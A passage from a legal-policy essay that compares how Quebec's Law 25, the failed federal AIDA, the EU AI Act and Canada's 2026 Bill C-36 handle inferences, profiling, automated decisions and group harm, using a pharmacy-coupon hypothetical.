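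That argument accounts for group harm better than the definition of personal information does. A retailer that can predict how a category of shoppers will behave gains power over them, whether or not it knows their names. But Déziel was explaining why privacy matters and did not propose a legal duty based on power. Law 25 limits that power mainly where it comes from information about identifiable people.

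### The CAI's case for using privacy law

The Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI) had set out its own view of AI before the government introduced Bill 64. It opened a consultation on 5 February 2020 and asked for comments by 20 March. Its *Document de consultation Intelligence artificielle* proposed 17 non-binding principles for discussion. The CAI used the results of the consultation in its brief on the bill, and its *Intelligence artificielle et protection des renseignements personnels* (2021) reports what respondents thought.

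The CAI opposed special rules for AI within privacy law. It argued that a legal definition of AI might be too narrow or too broad and would soon be out of date. It preferred rules on activities, such as profiling and automated decisions, that would apply regardless of the technology. This approach has a practical advantage, because a points table that a prison uses to estimate reoffending can harm someone as much as a neural network can, and a rule on automated decisions doesn't require a court to decide whether either counts as AI.

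Respondents accepted most of the principles but rejected a ban on using personal information in AI systems for illegitimate or malicious purposes. They found the terms vague and pointed out that a well-meant system can also do harm. The Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI) withdrew the ban. Respondents were more divided over the proposal to allow inferences only where they are necessary. Some thought necessity was an outdated test and suggested asking whether the inference was reasonable or its purpose legitimate. The CAI kept necessity because it thought an organisation should have to consider whether it needs a particular inference even when its purpose is legitimate.

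Other proposals aimed to make predictions easier to challenge. The CAI suggested that people should not have to prove an inference wrong to have it corrected, and some respondents wanted the organisation to have to prove it right. Marie would then not have to hand over medical records to show that she doesn't have diabetes. The CAI also wanted organisations to tell people, when collecting their data, that they would infer other information from it. Law 25 imposed narrower duties, which apply to profiling technology and fully automated decisions.

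Gratton has objected that privacy regulators are stretching their statutes to deal with AI. Val-des-Cerfs is a good test of that objection. In its 2020 document, the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI) wrote that the existing legislation covered only information that an organisation had collected, and acknowledged that some people thought this excluded inferences. It asked the government to make the duties apply explicitly to inferred information. Law 25 contains no general clause to that effect, but in Val-des-Cerfs in 2022 the CAI reached much the same result by interpreting the word "collect".

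The objection is weak as far as the definition of personal information goes, because that definition does not depend on where the information came from. Law 25 excludes created or inferred information from the right to data portability, which would be pointless if inferences were not personal information. Gratton had asked for this kind of clarification at the hearings.

The objection is stronger against the idea that an organisation collects what its own software produces, because in ordinary speech people collect things that already exist. The CAI can answer that an organisation could otherwise evade the limit on collection by calculating information it may not ask for. If a court preferred the ordinary meaning, Marie could still ask to see her diabetes score and have it corrected, but the chain would no longer have to show that it needed to create the score.

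## 2022 to 2026: separate AI laws and the renewed reliance on privacy law

In June 2022, a few months before the Val-des-Cerfs decision, the federal government introduced Bill C-27, which proposed to reform privacy law and regulate AI through separate statutes. One statute would have replaced PIPEDA's privacy rules, and a second would have created a tribunal to impose penalties under the new rules. The third, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), would have regulated AI systems directly. A law of that kind would give regulators less reason to stretch words such as "collect" to cover predictions.

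### AIDA and harm to individuals

AIDA's main duties would have fallen on whoever was responsible for a "high-impact" system. The law firm WeirFoulds lists risk assessments, measures to reduce bias and public reporting, backed by ministerial orders and new offences. These duties would have applied even if no one could be identified from the data. The bill described AI systems as processing data related to human activities, which can include records without names, so it could have covered the pharmacy's anonymous rule at the till.

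The original bill left the definition of high-impact systems to later regulations. In late 2023 the minister proposed amendments that named several classes, including systems used in hiring, health care, policing and the courts, and systems that decide whether to offer someone a service and at what price. The amendments also included duties for general-purpose AI models. A bank's credit-scoring software would probably have been covered. The pharmacy chain could have argued that a shampoo coupon wasn't covered because it discounts goods, not services.

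Even for a high-impact system, the bill defined harm as physical or psychological harm, property damage, or economic loss to an individual. The 132 customers who lose their discount each suffer an economic loss under this definition, but it is only $60 a year. If the chain did the same in 100 similar towns, it would keep $792,000 a year, and each customer would still lose only $60. The definition allowed an assessor to add up these losses but did not require it. It also left out the power over people that Déziel warned about in 2023, which a retailer can gain before any customer loses money.

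AIDA addressed discrimination through the concept of biased output, which it defined as output that treats someone worse, without justification, on a ground prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act. Disability is one of those grounds, so a model that withheld discounts from people it classified as diabetic might have produced biased output. Withholding discounts from people who shop after midnight would not have qualified unless those shoppers also shared a protected characteristic. AIDA repeated two of the gaps in existing law because it assessed harm person by person and relied on the usual list of protected groups.

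Christelle Tessono, a technology policy researcher at Princeton, wanted to change both the privacy and AI parts of the bill. In her 2023 paper *Aller au-delà des renseignements personnels*, she proposed that privacy law protect all "human-derived data", including anonymised data. The term comes from Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa. For AIDA, Tessono wanted clear limits on systems that affect the health or finances of individuals and communities, and on systems that profile people and influence their behaviour. She also wanted the Privacy Commissioner to enforce the rules independently.

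Protecting human-derived data would bring the anonymous rule used at the till under privacy law, but most of that law's tools would not work there. People cannot consent to the use of a record no longer linked to them, or ask to correct it. The useful protection would be limits on what the chain may do with the data, which a legislature could put in either a privacy statute or an AI statute.

Parliament never settled the matter. Its session ended on 6 January 2025, and Bill C-27 died with it.

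### The European and Quebec proposals

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It bans some uses of AI and imposes stricter duties on listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. The bans have applied since February 2025. One covers systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a person or specific group, such as people in a difficult economic situation, to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Act therefore recognises groups more explicitly than AIDA did.

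The Act also treats profiling more strictly. The provider of a system on the high-risk list can normally avoid the extra duties by showing that the system performs only a minor task, but not if the system profiles people. However, the Act uses the definition of profiling from European privacy law, which applies only when personal data is involved. Discounts in shops are not on the high-risk list. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them and lightening the burden on smaller companies.

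Quebec considered a similar law. In spring 2023 the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, a body that advises the provincial government, began a public consultation on how to regulate AI. Its working group on governance finished its report that October. According to the Conseil's *Le cadre de gouvernance de l'intelligence artificielle*, the group wanted a framework law that would ban the most dangerous uses, impose conditions on risky ones and leave harmless ones largely alone. An independent body would inspect systems, handle complaints and impose penalties. Like the CAI, the group preferred to regulate uses rather than the technology, but it thought generative AI and very capable systems might need their own rules.

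The report went further than AIDA on group harm, recommending that the law's remedies consider harm to certain groups from both an individual and a collective point of view. It did not specify who would bring a collective claim, which is the practical difficulty with the 132 customers. The group did not try to draft the law in detail, partly because it had only a summer for its discussions. It consulted Diane Poitras, the president of the CAI, and Christian Gagné, the director of the Laval institute where Déziel leads the work on ethics. Déziel is not on its list of participants. In 2024 the Council also advised the government to move towards a framework law.

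The working group noted that Ottawa and Quebec could both legislate on AI, as they do on the environment, as long as each stayed within its own powers. It wanted any Quebec law to fit with Bill C-27, which was still before Parliament.

### The case for finding the gaps first

After Bill C-27 died, the idea that Canada should rely on its existing laws to regulate AI gained support. Antoine Guilmain, a privacy lawyer who teaches at the Université de Sherbrooke, argued for this approach before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics on 26 November 2025 (*Evidence*, 2025). He said that copyright, liability and data-protection law already apply to AI, and that Quebec already requires transparency about automated decisions. He recommended that the government assess current law and identify its gaps before tabling anything like AIDA again.

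Guilmain also thought legislatures should take their time. Quebec took five years to respond to the European privacy regulation of 2016, and the EU was already reconsidering the timetable of its AI Act. He counted at least 70 references to future regulations in the latest version of AIDA, which was only 20 pages long, so companies could not have learned much from it about their actual duties. He objected to the number of assessments AIDA required over a system's life, and said Law 25 already put small and medium-sized businesses in untenable situations.

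Some evidence supports Déziel's view that existing law has force. The privacy commissioners of Canada, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta did not need an AI statute to investigate OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT and one of the largest AI developers. In 2026 they published a joint report on OpenAI's violations of Canadian privacy law. *Privacy and AI with Teresa Scassa* (2026), a PolCommTech podcast page, refers listeners to the report.

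But looking for gaps first can reveal large ones. Guilmain told the committee that data-protection laws were "working pretty well", which is a reasonable judgement for files about named people. The CAI's 2020 consultation, a similar exercise, pointed to risks that remain even when a system stops using personal information. Someone who follows Guilmain's method could therefore still propose a new law, although a shorter one than AIDA.

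The same hearing also dealt with superintelligence, a risk even further from privacy law. Luc Thériault, the Bloc Québécois member who had proposed the study, said he was struck by a public statement on this kind of AI, which would surpass people at every mental task. Malo Bourgon, head of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, testified that the race to build it could end in human extinction. He thought most current applications could be regulated like other new technologies, but that the most advanced systems required an international agreement. Rules on personal information would do very little about that danger, however likely or unlikely it is.

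On 5 February 2026, Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, promised the committee that he would modernise privacy law so that people's rights remain central as AI develops (*Témoignages*, 2026, French transcript). He said he had met that morning with Black Canadians working in technology, who were worried about bias, and that the government was considering transparency and automated decisions in its legislation for that reason.

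### The federal bills of June 2026

The government then introduced two bills. Bill C-34, of 10 June, deals with social media, chatbots and other online services. Its aims include protecting children's physical and mental health and reducing people's exposure to harmful content, according to Droit-inc's *Réformes majeures aux lois fédérales régissant la protection de la vie privée* (2026). Bill C-36, of 15 June, would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. No general AI statute accompanies it, so much of the regulation of AI would again fall to privacy law.

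The clearest change concerns inferences. Bill C-36's definition of personal information expressly includes information inferred about an identifiable person, according to Osler's *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)* (2026), a law-firm guide to which Éloïse Gratton contributed. CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic in Ottawa, calls this important in its commentary *Bill C-36* (2026) because privacy risks now often come from what organisations predict about people.

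Suppose the pharmacy chain opens a shop in Ontario, where the federal statute would apply. A diabetes score under a customer's name would be personal information, and the chain could use it only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The factors include how sensitive the information is, whether the business has a legitimate need, and whether it could meet that need in a less intrusive way at a similar cost. Because this test covers use as well as collection, the argument over whether a company "collects" what its own software produces would matter less than in Quebec. A company that failed the test could face a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

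The bill keeps consent as the main basis for using personal information but adds exceptions. One lets an organisation use the information for a legitimate interest if that interest outweighs any foreseeable harm to the person and a reasonable person would expect the use. The organisation must first assess the privacy risks, and it may not rely on the exception to influence someone's behaviour or decisions. Gowling WLG, where Guilmain is a partner, reads this last condition as effectively requiring express consent for personalised pricing and targeted advertising. The government seems to have had such pricing in mind, since its background document names "inappropriate surveillance pricing" as an unfair use of personal information (DLA Piper, 2026).

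The chain might reply that it withholds coupons from people who will buy anyway, so it isn't trying to influence them. It would still have to show that customers would reasonably expect it to use a health prediction this way, which would be hard.

Another exception in the bill would permit companies to use de-identified information for internal research, analysis and development without consent. The chain could remove the names from the 200 customers' survey answers and look for the pattern that predicts diabetes, even if some of those customers objected. The legal question would arise later, when the chain applied the pattern to a named customer.

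The bill's rule on automated decisions is broader than Law 25's in one respect. Blakes' *Third Time's the Charm* notes that it covers technology that assists human judgement as well as technology that replaces it. The rule would therefore still apply if a clerk approved whatever the software recommended. On request, the organisation would have to explain what type of information it used, where that information came from and which factors mattered most. The person affected could then put their case to an employee able to review the decision.

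These individual rights apply only if the system's output could have a legal or similarly significant effect. Bill C-27 would have required only a significant impact. A refused mortgage would meet the new test, but an effect of $5 a month probably would not. Osler's list of contraventions that carry administrative penalties also does not include the duty to explain. A company that ignored a request would not face an immediate penalty, but the new regulator could order it to give the explanation, and knowingly disobeying that order would be an offence.

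Enforcement would move from the Privacy Commissioner, an independent officer of Parliament, to a commission appointed by the government. CIPPIC finds this troubling, and it is close to the opposite of what Tessono had asked for. A practical argument for the change is that the same commission would supervise chatbots and could coordinate with the Competition Bureau on issues such as personalised pricing, which raises both competition and privacy questions. That would be useful only if the commission were willing to act against companies the government wanted to attract.

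People could also sue for losses, but only after an official finding, a compliance agreement or a conviction. CIPPIC thinks class actions may be possible, but wanted the bill to explicitly allow them and set fixed damages. Customers who have each lost $60 would benefit most from both changes.

None of this was law by the autumn of 2026. Bill C-36 had reached second reading without debate when Parliament rose for the summer. Rijo's *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (2026) reported on 19 September that Parliament would decide the bill's fate in the fall session. Even if the bill passes, it may not take effect until about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). PIPEDA would continue to apply until then.

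### How the two kinds of law compare

The table compares the two privacy laws with the two AI laws on inferences, profiling and group harm.

| | Law 25 | Bill C-36 | AIDA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference about a named person | Personal information, according to the CAI | Personal information by definition | No general rule | Left mainly to privacy law |
| Profiling | Tracking functions off until activated | Consent probably needed to influence behaviour | Duties only for high-impact systems | Listed systems that profile are always high-risk |
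| Harm to a group without names | Mostly outside the law | Outside the law if data is anonymised | Counted as harm to individuals | Some bans protect groups |

A privacy statute applies only if someone is identifiable, but it then covers small matters as well as large ones, so Marie can ask to see even a trivial entry in her file. AI statutes can apply to anonymous data, but they reserve most of their duties for systems that could do serious damage. The anonymous rule at the pharmacy till escapes both kinds of law because it involves no identifiable customer and $60 a year is too little to make a system high-risk. Legislators who wanted to stop it would probably do better with a direct rule on pricing, for instance in consumer law, than with a general privacy or AI statute.

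The argument for an AI statute is stronger where the harm is serious and comes from data that nobody collected. According to PolCommTech's summary of a podcast published on 2 December 2026, Scassa discussed how minority communities can suffer both when AI developers leave them out of the data and when the communities have no say in how it is used. If a hospital's model performs badly on Indigenous patients because few of them were in the training data, those patients may have no misuse of information to complain about. *Ewert* shows that a duty to keep accurate records can sometimes address such a problem, but a duty to test the system for bias before using it would address it more directly. AIDA would have imposed such a duty for high-impact systems. Bill C-36 would not, but it would make testing easier by letting organisations re-identify people in de-identified data to check whether a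 model is fair and accurate.

Scassa also argued that policymakers lack urgency about updating privacy law for AI, and discussed why the government is moving away from legislating on how AI uses data. On that view, Guilmain's advice to go slowly has a drawback, because people must keep relying on a statute from 2000 in the meantime.

At a 2025 conference on AI governance, Déziel presented a case study on responsible AI in medical imaging, according to the IAPP profile. It covered PACS-AI, a platform for running AI models on the scans in a hospital's image archive. A scan stored under a patient's name is sensitive personal information, so privacy law governs who may open it and why. But the hospital could follow every confidentiality rule without finding out whether the model reads one group's scans less accurately than another's.

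Bill C-36 could also affect the research that Déziel has long defended. It drops two exceptions, proposed in Bill C-27, that would have let companies disclose personal information without consent for research and for socially beneficial purposes. A company that makes wearable heart monitors might find it harder to share identifiable readings with hospital researchers, even for a study of whether an AI model works equally well for all patients.
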